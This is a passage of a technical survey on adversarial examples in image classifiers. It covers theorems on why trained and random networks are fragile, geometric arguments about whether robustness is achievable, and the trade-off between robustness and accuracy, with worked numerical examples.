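$$w=\frac1d\sum_{q=1}^{k} y_q\,\mu_q , \qquad \text{answer}=\operatorname{sign}\,\langle w,x\rangle .$$

At the centre of breed $r$, every term vanishes except its own, and the score is exactly $y_r$. The classifier is therefore right about all 100 centres. The shortest way to the boundary runs straight along $w$, and its length is the size of the score divided by the length of $w$:

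$$\frac{1}{\|w\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k/d}}=\sqrt{d/k}.$$

With these numbers it is 10, while each centre has length 100. Anything slightly longer flips the answer.

To move a cat to the boundary, the attacker subtracts 1% of every cat centre and adds 1% of every dog centre. The cat's own breed now contributes 0.99 to the score instead of 1. The other 49 cat breeds contribute $-0.01$ each, or $-0.49$ together, and the 50 dog breeds contribute another $-0.50$. The classifier adds all hundred small changes together, which brings the total to zero.

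A nearest-centre classifier gives an input the label of the closest centre. Any two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, about 141, and the boundary between them lies halfway. An attacker therefore has to move an input that starts at a centre by $\sqrt{2d}/2$, about 71, to change its label. The altered cat is 10 away from its own centre and at least 140 from every other, so this classifier still labels it correctly. Both rules are perfect on unaltered centres, but the nearest-centre rule tolerates a change seven times as large. The ratio is $\sqrt{k/2}$, so it grows with the number of clusters, $k$.

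The signed sum illustrates the mechanism but is not a theorem about neural networks. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) use it as the intuition for their proof about trained two-layer ReLU networks. That proof gives the size of the attack only up to a constant factor.

### What the theorems establish

The first theorem, by Vardi and colleagues, is about single training points. It assumes $m$ points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles, with a reasonable share in each class. If $p$ is the largest overlap (inner product) between any two of them, the number of points has to satisfy

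$$m\leq\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

Every two-layer ReLU network that meets the KKT conditions is then fragile. An attacker can flip the network's answer on every training example by adding or subtracting the same vector, which is proportional to the signed sum of the training points and no longer than a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$. Yet with at least $m$ hidden units, a network can fit the same data and withstand changes of length proportional to $\sqrt d$.

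Adding hidden units or changing the random start doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any width and any start from which training reaches a low loss. The harmful change depends only on the training data, so the same change works against every network of this kind trained on that data. This may be why the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues carried over from one network to another.

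The effect extends beyond the conditions of the proof. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with random points in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ up to 1,000, and used as many as $d^{1.5}$ training points, which is over 31,000 at the largest size. One small change still flipped the network's classification of every point whose score was within about 10% of the lowest, and these points made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

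The proof has two serious limitations. It requires fewer training points than dimensions, and it covers robustness only on the training points. Frei and colleagues removed both limitations by studying clustered data. Their result needs about $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, roughly 8,500 for the hundred breeds, and allows far more. With high probability, every network that meets the KKT conditions then classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but moving those examples a distance proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ along the signed sum of the cluster centres flips nearly all of these networks' answers. A hand-built network with one thresholded unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands changes of length proportional to $\sqrt d$.

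The bias toward small parameters that makes these networks fragile also makes them accurate. Large networks can memorise their training data and fail on everything else, and in this setting the bias prevents that. Removing it altogether might eliminate the accuracy along with the fragility.

Frei and colleagues also note that a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is both accurate and robust here when the clusters are tight. The training data therefore contain enough information to build a robust classifier. This is stronger evidence that training causes the fragility than any result on photographs, because nobody can write down a robust classifier for photographs to confirm that one exists.

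KKT conditions describe where training would end after infinite time, but they don't show what the network has learned. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed ordinary gradient descent step by step on clusters with orthogonal centres. They proved that after a finite number of steps, every hidden unit that adds to the "cat" score has weights that point approximately towards the average of all the cat centres, rather than towards the centre for any one breed. The same is true of the "dog" units and the dog centres.

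In the worked example, such a network reaches its boundary after the same 1% changes as the signed sum, at the same distance of 10. The simple classifier therefore closely approximates what training produces. Li and colleagues suspect that networks do something similar with real images, merging many recognisable and fairly robust features into one that is predictive but fragile. If so, some non-robust features are products of training, which fits the previous section's finding that they depend on the learner as well as the data.

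### Finer labels and a different activation

The hundred-breeds example suggests training the network on breed labels. Li and colleagues proved that this remedy works in their setting. They trained a network to identify the cluster, then added up the cluster probabilities within each class to get the two-class answer. Each unit now points at a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands changes proportional to $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant factor.

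Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. The same paper describes a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but remains fragile, because each unit mixes its own centre with the sum for the whole class. Gradient descent avoids that network and finds the robust one. So the algorithm's bias isn't harmful in itself, and changing the labels can make it favour robust networks.

To test the idea on real images, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on two-class versions of standard datasets. One task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the other was to tell five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. Networks trained on all ten labels had higher robust accuracy on these two-class tasks than networks trained on two labels. The improvement is limited, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks described earlier were also trained on all ten labels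 and still had zero robust accuracy at the usual budget. Ten labels may be too few, because a class such as "dog" contains many breeds, poses and body parts, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, left the labels alone and changed the activation, the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. Their version raises the ReLU output to a power $p$ and divides by a power of the weights' length:

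$$\frac{\max(0,\langle x,w\rangle)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}} .$$

For inputs of length 1, this equals the ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. When $p=1$, it is plain ReLU. Raising $p$ weakens the response of any unit whose weights point in a different direction from the input.

In the example with a hundred breeds, a unit that points at the average of the 50 cat centres makes an angle with each of them whose cosine is $1/\sqrt{50}$, about 0.14. With $p=3$, its response to a cat is multiplied by the square of that cosine, 0.02, while a unit that points at one breed keeps its full response to that breed. When training starts from very small weights, the units first turn towards a direction and only later grow. In the first phase, plain ReLU units turn towards the average, while units with $p\geq3$ tend to turn towards single centres.

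In 2024, Min and Vidal proved that a network built from single centres would be robust, and that ReLU units near the average direction move closer to it, while units with $p\geq3$ move away. They had only experiments to show that training would reach the robust network. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that it does for any $p$ above 2. Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) describe clusters in which the points scatter around each centre in a bell-shaped cloud.

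The later paper also shows that no classifier can reliably withstand a change of length $\sqrt2/2$ times the length of a centre, which is 71 in the worked example. The most accurate classifier for these data, which amounts to the nearest-centre rule, comes very close to that limit. When the clusters are tight, ordinary training by gradient flow, with the modified activation and no adversarial examples, also produces a network that comes close to the limit.

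But the activation has to suit the data. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks both failed to become robust. A linear classifier also failed, as did a network that used tanh, another common activation. Only the modified activation with $p=3$ came near the optimum.

Min and Vidal had already tried higher powers on real images in 2024. When trained to tell odd digits from even ones, two-layer networks became more robust as $p$ increased, and any power above 1 gave slightly better clean accuracy than ReLU. The units' internal responses were more varied than those of ReLU units, but the units did not learn individual digits, as the theory would suggest they should. The activation seems to help for a reason related to the theory, but the proof doesn't explain it.

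### Networks are fragile before training begins

Untrained networks with random weights are also fragile, so fragility can arise without gradient descent. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved in 2020 that such networks are fragile if they are fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, and their layers get narrower. Later papers weakened and finally removed the condition on width.

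*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an input. The result holds for random ReLU networks of any fixed depth. For activations such as tanh, where negating the input negates the output, only the first layer has to be random, and the rest of the network can have any width or depth.

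The theorem also covers fully connected networks, for which it gives concrete numbers. For an input of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, as in the worked example, and a tanh-type activation, there is about a 98% probability that some change of length 12 or less flips the sign of the network's output, unless that output is exactly zero. The proof uses a geometric fact about rotations in high dimensions and, unlike earlier proofs, doesn't give a method for finding the change. For convolutional networks, the theorem also assumes many channels, or numbers, at each position of the input. A colour photograph has three, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary image classifiers.

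An untrained network's answers are meaningless, so a flipped one isn't a mistake in the usual sense. Vardi and colleagues object to using the fragility of random networks to explain adversarial examples, because trained networks are not random and may have lost the properties they started with. The objection is fair, but the random-network results show that fragility is present before training, so the question becomes why training fails to remove it.

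The theorem of Frei and colleagues holds wherever training begins, so random initial weights alone do not explain the fragility in the cluster problems. Initial weights can matter in other cases. If the training data vary in only a few directions, gradient descent barely changes a network's weights along the others, and an attacker can exploit any large random weights left there. Consistent with this, Min and Vidal found that even their modified activation needs small initial weights to produce a robust network.

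### How far the proofs reach

All the theorems described here about trained networks apply only to two-layer networks and idealised data. They assume that the cluster centres are nearly at right angles to each other, but real classes such as cats and dogs share features like fur, ears and four legs. Handwritten digits fit this assumption a little better. Min and Vidal found that, after subtracting the average image, two pictures of the same digit are usually strongly correlated, while pictures of different digits are weakly or negatively correlated.

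The required dimensions can also be very large. Frei and colleagues allow the points in a cluster to lie about as far from its centre as the centre is from zero. For clusters that wide, their condition fails in 10,000 dimensions for any number of clusters, and two clusters need more than a million dimensions. Li and colleagues assume that the dimension grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, yet they saw feature averaging in an experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. Such conditions probably reflect the limits of the proofs more than the limits of the effect.

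Min and Vidal's positive result assumes that every cluster centre has at least one unit that starts clearly closer to it than to the other centres of its class. Random starting weights don't satisfy this in high dimensions, but training from random weights still reached the robust network in their experiments. Their main theorem also uses the squared error instead of the logistic loss.

Even when its bias favors the robust solution, real gradient descent, which takes finite steps, may not reach it in a reasonable time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a minimal case, a network with two hidden units trained on two points at $-1$ and $+1$ on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Gradient descent approaches it, but after $t$ steps the remaining gap is proportional to $1/\ln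 t$.

Training is slow because the gradients of the loss shrink as the network becomes more confident, so the weights grow only logarithmically. The boundary's position is a fraction. Its denominator grows at this logarithmic rate, while its numerator settles at a value fixed by the starting weights. In about a tenth of successful runs, the numerator settles at 1 or more. The denominator must then reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position, 0. That takes on the order of $e^{100}$ steps, a number with more than 40 digits. A common way of choosing the initial weights starts the boundary exactly at 0, but training first pushes it away.

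Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is true only of the final stage of convergence. By the same calculation, getting within 0.1 takes a few hundred thousand steps at the step size in their experiments. Their guarantee for a finite number of steps is also weak, since it proves a shortfall of only about 2% of the margin early on, and less later. A network that achieves 90% of the best possible margin isn't fragile in the way AlexNet was. They expect larger networks to converge no faster, which is plausible but unproved.

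Extending the fragility theorems to deep networks is harder. The result about KKT conditions covers homogeneous networks of any depth, including many convolutional ones, but whether all the solutions it allows are fragile has to be proved separately. ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, are not homogeneous, and Vardi wrote in 2022 that their implicit bias was not well understood. For trained networks with more than two layers, the evidence here comes from experiments with the four-layer ReLU network that failed on clusters and the ResNet18 networks that became more robust with finer labels. The 2025 convolutional theorem covers deep networks, but only before training.

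## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The proofs in the previous section depend on how a network is trained or how its weights are initialized. Three papers from 2018 argued, without relying on such details, that every classifier in a space with thousands of dimensions has adversarial examples close to most inputs. Their mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the data are spread widely through the space, and natural images don't appear to be.

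### Concentration of measure

Almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. On an ordinary globe, a random point is equally likely to be at any height between the two poles. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate, such as its height above or below the equator, is only about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. In 3,072 dimensions, the number for a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.018, so almost the whole surface lies within a few hundredths of the equator.

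As a result, a slightly enlarged hemisphere covers nearly everything. On a globe, adding all the points within 0.1 of the northern hemisphere raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same addition leaves out fewer than one point in seven million. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and they quantify it with the function

$$\alpha(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{\,1-\mu(A_\varepsilon)\;:\;\mu(A)\geq\tfrac12\,\big\}.$$

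Here $\mu(A)$ is the share of the space that a set $A$ covers, and $A_\varepsilon$ is $A$ together with everything within $\varepsilon$ of it. So $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ is the largest share of the space that can lie farther than $\varepsilon$ from a set covering at least half of it. On high-dimensional spheres, $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ shrinks extremely fast as $\varepsilon$ increases.

The set doesn't have to be a hemisphere, because of results called isoperimetric inequalities. The oldest is that a disc has the shortest edge of any flat shape with the same area, so adding a thin border increases its area the least. On a sphere, the shape that grows least is a cap, the region around a pole, so any other set of the same size, however scattered, grows at least as much.

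This applies to a classifier when the set is all the inputs it gets wrong. If the errors cover a noticeable share of the space, almost every point lies close to one of them.

### One per cent of a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, proved this for the two-sphere task mentioned earlier, with the data spread evenly over spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, with $p$ at least one half, then the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

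$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies below. The theorem makes no assumption about the model.

Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions wrong. To keep its errors as far as possible from everything else, it should gather them into a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, a point's height above the equator follows a bell curve very closely, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072}=0.018$. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap starts at a height of

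$$\frac{2.326}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.042 .$$

Half of all points lie on the cap's side of the equator, and the farthest of these, on the equator itself, are only 0.042 from the cap. So at least half of the sphere lies within 0.042 of an error, and any other arrangement of the errors would bring points closer to them. By the same reasoning, 99% of points lie within 0.084 of an error.

For comparison, two random points are about $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. This is because the squared distance between points $x$ and $y$ on the unit sphere is $2-2\langle x,y\rangle$, and in high dimensions two random directions are almost at right angles, so $\langle x,y\rangle$ is close to zero. The nearest error is therefore about 34 times closer than a random point. A cap covering 1% of the surface of a globe reaches down only to latitude 78.5°, a long way from most places, while in 3,072 dimensions a 1% cap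 reaches down to 2.4°.

The distance grows very slowly as accuracy improves. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.086. These figures rely on the bell-curve approximation. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives an explicit bound on the average distance without that approximation, and for a 1% error rate the bound is 0.077.

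Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on the spheres in 500 dimensions. At every error rate they could measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the theorem allows, so on this task the distance could have been much larger only if the networks had made fewer errors. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters did about as well as a much simpler one.

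The theorem doesn't apply to a model that makes no errors. The simpler network computes a weighted sum of squares, which suits the task, and after training on 50 million different points it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With a million points, it still made the rare errors described earlier. But the training objective also contributes to the errors. When the team started this network from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

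### Theorems that cover every classifier

Nobody expects photographs to lie on two spheres. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a generator produces the images. It draws a list of $d$ random numbers from a bell curve and turns the list into a picture, as many image-generating networks do. The generator must also be smooth: changing the list by a distance $r$ changes the picture by at most $Lr$, for some constant $L$. If no class accounts for more than half of the images, then for any classifier

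$$\Pr\big(\text{a change of size}\leq\eta\text{ alters the label}\big)\;\geq\;1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

Setting $\eta=2L$ makes the right-hand side 0.83. If pictures are scaled to a typical length of about $\sqrt d$ and $L$ is 1, a change of about 20% of a picture's length is enough to cause a misclassification for most pictures when $d$ is 100, and about 2% is enough when $d$ is 10,000. Under the same assumptions, two accurate classifiers share most of these harmful changes, which would help explain why attacks transfer between networks.

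Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the generator. They let each class have any distribution on the sphere or on the cube of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, provided that its density stays below some limit. For the cube, let $U_c$ be the highest density of class $c$ compared with that of a uniform spread. If the classifier assigns the label $c$ to at most half of the cube, then a random image from that class is either misclassified or within $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different label, with probability at least

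$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

This form of the bound corrects a misprint in the original statement. For a class spread uniformly over the cube, $U_c$ is 1, and the formula guarantees that at least 99.3% of images are within a distance of 1. Two random images in 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart.

Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes. The result is far weaker under the more common limit on the largest change to any one value. At the usual limit of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee, even for uniform data. Shafahi and colleagues found that some sets in the cube do grow as slowly as the formula allows under this measure, so the weakness isn't just due to a loose proof.

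Unlike the theorem about spheres, both of these theorems apply even to a classifier that makes no errors, because any change of label counts as a success for the attacker, whether or not the right answer has also changed. If a tiny alteration changes a perfect classifier's answer, the altered image belongs to another class. For such a classifier, the theorems therefore imply that the classes themselves almost touch. No learner, human or machine, could be robust on such data.

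### How much depends on the data being spread out

The factor $U_c$ can be enormous in high dimensions, even when a class is only mildly restricted. Suppose that the images of one class used only half of the brightness range for each of their 3,072 values. The class would then fill only $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, so its density would be at least $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits. The formula would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 26, which is more than the distance between two random images.

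Shafahi and colleagues were aware of this and discussed several ways to escape their theorems. One is that real images might lie on a thin, low-dimensional surface, which would make $U_c$ infinite. They answered that an attacker could thicken the surface by adding a little random noise to every pixel before starting the attack. But unless the noise is very heavy, the thickened surface still has an exponentially small volume, and the guarantee remains vacuous.

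Shafahi and colleagues' best evidence that the number of dimensions isn't decisive comes from enlarged handwritten digits. They replaced each pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by $b^2$ without adding information. They proved that the smallest change able to defeat every possible classifier then grows by a factor of exactly $b$, as does the length of the image vector, so the larger images are no harder to classify robustly in relative terms. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the larger images, which the researchers attribute to weak training. With adversarial training, the tolerated change doubled each time the image's width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

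A comparison with CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions, slightly more than CIFAR-10 images, and both tasks have ten classes. But the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs are more varied than digits and so more spread out. That may be part of the reason, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

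Gilmer and colleagues had already found that no bound as strong as the one they proved for the sphere could hold for handwritten digits. A sphere extends equally far in all directions, but digit images vary mostly along about 100. The team cut off the extreme end of the direction with the most variation, which gave them a region that contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a random digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away on average. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a 1.4% error rate, but its errors were almost four times as far away, at about 5.0. The geometry of digit images therefore leaves plenty of room for training to improve robustness.

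The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues also falls well short of explaining how fragile real networks are. With the constants they estimated for a generator trained on CIFAR-10, it guarantees that a change of 10% of an image's length is enough to alter the label of at least a quarter of images. For an ordinary network, a change of 0.02% was enough for the same share, and for an adversarially trained one 0.2%. By these estimates, a network could be fifty times as robust as the adversarially trained one without contradicting the theorem.

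### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They define a classifier as $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-robust if an attacker who can move an input by $\varepsilon$ causes an error on at most a share $\delta$ of the data. If such a classifier exists for inputs in the unit ball in $n$ dimensions, then for at least one class there must be a set $S$ with

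$$q(S)\geq 1-\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{Vol}(S)\leq C\,e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

Here $q(S)$ is the share of the class that lies in $S$, and $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier labels as that class. If the classes are equally common, the condition holds for all of them, with a somewhat larger $\delta$. Pal and colleagues call such a class concentrated, but later papers say "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which has nearly the opposite effect here.

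The proof uses the same geometry as the inevitability theorems. To be safe from an attacker, an input has to lie at least $\varepsilon$ inside the region with the right label. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Removing a layer 0.01 thick from the unit ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about $4\times10^{-14}$ of its volume, and other shapes inside the ball lose at least as large a share. A robust classifier must therefore have nearly all of its data in this small interior.

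Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated, because localised classes could all lie in the same small set. Each class $k$ must have a set $S_k$ that contains at least a share $1-\delta$ of the class, and at most a share $\gamma$ of any class may lie within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. They prove that a robust classifier then exists, with an error of at most $\delta+\gamma$ under attack. They build it by giving the label $k$ to every point within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ and then resolving the few overlaps.

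They also constructed an example on the sphere, where the earlier theorems seem most discouraging. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point $P$, measured along the surface, and its density rises steeply towards $P$ so that every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at 0.1 from $P$ separates the classes, and the only inputs at real risk are those of the first class near the cut.

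We can easily do even better in 3,072 dimensions, where nearly all of the second class lies near the equator relative to $P$, about 1.57 from $P$. If we move the cut out to 0.8, every point of the first class and more than 99.9% of the second can withstand a change of 0.7, about 17 times the 0.042 calculated earlier for a sphere with the same number of dimensions. The inevitability theorem of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't apply because the density of the first class has no upper limit.

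These results show that a robust classifier exists but in general don't show how to find one, so they are compatible with the proofs that finding one can take too much computation. Pal and colleagues did construct a classifier for the special case of classes that lie near low-dimensional flat subspaces. It classified handwritten digits correctly under some changes large enough to defeat a standard defence.

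### Measuring whether natural images are spread out

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested which case real images fall under. Earlier comparisons had mostly used different pictures at different sizes. This team instead shrank high-resolution originals, so that the content stayed the same while the number of dimensions changed. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and pictures from ten AI image generators, classified by generator.

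To measure how localised a class is, they drew a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated its volume. If the volume is $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, a larger $\lambda$ means a more localised class. When image size increased from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generators. So the share of the space that a class fills shrinks at least exponentially as dimensions are added, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes useless. For a $\lambda$ of 0.8, it guarantees adversarial examples only if the attacker can change a typical pixel value by about half of the full brightness range.

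The estimates are rough. A box in $n$ dimensions has no volume unless it contains more than $n$ images, so the team flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered each class's few hundred or few thousand originals to make at least 30,000 versions. A box around these versions misses any part of the class that the originals don't represent, which makes the class look smaller than it is. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. At the attack sizes studied, the bound would become informative only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.0003, and the smallest estimate for any class was 0.66.

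High-resolution classifiers could be robust if the data were localised, but the trained networks were not robust. The team trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four image sizes, three datasets and four defence settings (no defence, adversarial training, image compression or noise removal). For each network, they found the smallest mean squared change per pixel value that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the result for the most robust network at the smallest and largest image sizes. The last two columns convert this result to the total length of the change.

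| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Total length, 64 × 64 | Total length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generators | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions grows. This is true of the change per pixel, which fell by a factor of about 6 to 23. The total length of the change rose, but by less than the 6.25-fold increase in the length of the images. Forcing a network to give one particular wrong label took, on average, two to four times the mean squared change needed to cause any wrong label, and the absolute difference shrank at higher resolutions.

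An argument from the proof about enlarged digits suggests that the extra fragility comes from the networks rather than the geometry. A 256 × 256 image can be shrunk by averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels, then classified by a robust 64 × 64 network. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per pixel as against the small network alone. Yet the best networks trained directly on 256 × 256 images tolerated changes about 4 to 11 times smaller than the small network did. Shrinking the image discards detail and so loses some clean accuracy, but the extra fragility is avoidable for any image that is still recognisable at the smaller size.

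The study doesn't establish whether the trend comes from geometry, data or architecture. It also doesn't test whether the classes are far enough apart to meet the second condition of Pal and colleagues, a test it describes as intractable for real image distributions.

### What geometry still implies for natural images

The theorems apply to every learner, including the human brain, when the data are spread out. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision does withstand small changes, then a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can't be a correct description of natural images. In that case, no proof from 2018 would rule out a machine that matches human robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes the sphere bound as "a warning about geometry" and not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

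Geometry can still limit a classifier on natural images if something other than the data is spread out, such as random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise. Under this inequality, among sets of equal probability, those on one side of a flat cut grow most slowly as nearby points are added. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a photograph, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The noise typically moves the photograph a distance of about 5.5, but at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an image the classifier gets wrong. This limit holds for any photograph and any classifier with that error rate, including a person. A classifier can raise the limit only by making fewer errors under noise.

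A network's weights can be spread out too. Daniely's proof for untrained networks applies an isoperimetric inequality to random weights, so it needs no assumption about how images are distributed. Training changes those weights, but measurements by Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the inputs a trained network assigns to each class are still far more spread out than the real members of that class. The old geometric argument may therefore apply much better to the classes these networks have learned than to the images they learned from.

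## What does robustness cost in accuracy, data, model size and computation?

Robust classifiers of natural images are geometrically possible, but theorists have proposed that robustness may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and may require more training data, a larger model, or more computation than anyone can carry out. The proofs are sound, but they concern simplified tasks, and researchers disagree about how closely real tasks resemble them.

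### Accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually do worse on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no method can avoid this loss, even with unlimited data. An input belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ with equal probability and consists of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }0.95\\-y&\text{with probability }0.05\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(\frac{3y}{\sqrt d},\,1\Big).$$

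The first feature predicts the class correctly 95% of the time. Each of the others follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred slightly to the correct class's side of zero. If $d$ is 10,000, the centre is 0.03 from zero, and each of these features alone predicts the class correctly about 51% of the time.

Averaging the weak features cancels most of their noise. The average still has a mean of $3/\sqrt d$ in the right direction, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt d$. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

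Suppose an attacker can change every feature by $6/\sqrt d$, which is 0.06 in the example. Shifting each weak feature towards the wrong class moves the mean of their average from $3/\sqrt d$ to $-3/\sqrt d$, so the average gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change this small cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

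No classifier can combine the two advantages. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is $e$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,e=19e .$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. The first feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary inputs, and the classifier must get at least four fifths of these right, so it must usually follow the weak features when they conflict with the first. The attacker creates the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs, and the classifier then follows the weak features to the wrong answer at least four times in five. It gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, which is 19% of all inputs. In the original 5%, every feature now points to the wrong class.

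In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether photographs are like this by measuring how far apart the classes are in four image collections. They compared every training image with the nearest one from another class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They left out a few duplicate or very noisy images from two of the collections.

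| Images | Usual perturbation budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

They also proved that if any two possible members of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest member is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than $r$. An attacker who moves an input by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

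Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, but the theorem needs the distances between whole classes and, as they acknowledge, they measured only samples. Inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though that task has a proven trade-off. Among 50,000 such inputs with $d=10{,}000$, any two from different classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. Scattered points in a high-dimensional space are nearly always far apart, even when their classes overlap.

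Their training experiments are better evidence. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43.5% on new ones. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises abrupt changes in the output, robust accuracy on new images was 48.6%. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised it to 52.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Some of the apparent trade-off is therefore a failure to generalise from limited data.

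Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that the trade-off is not inherent, because people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile cues.

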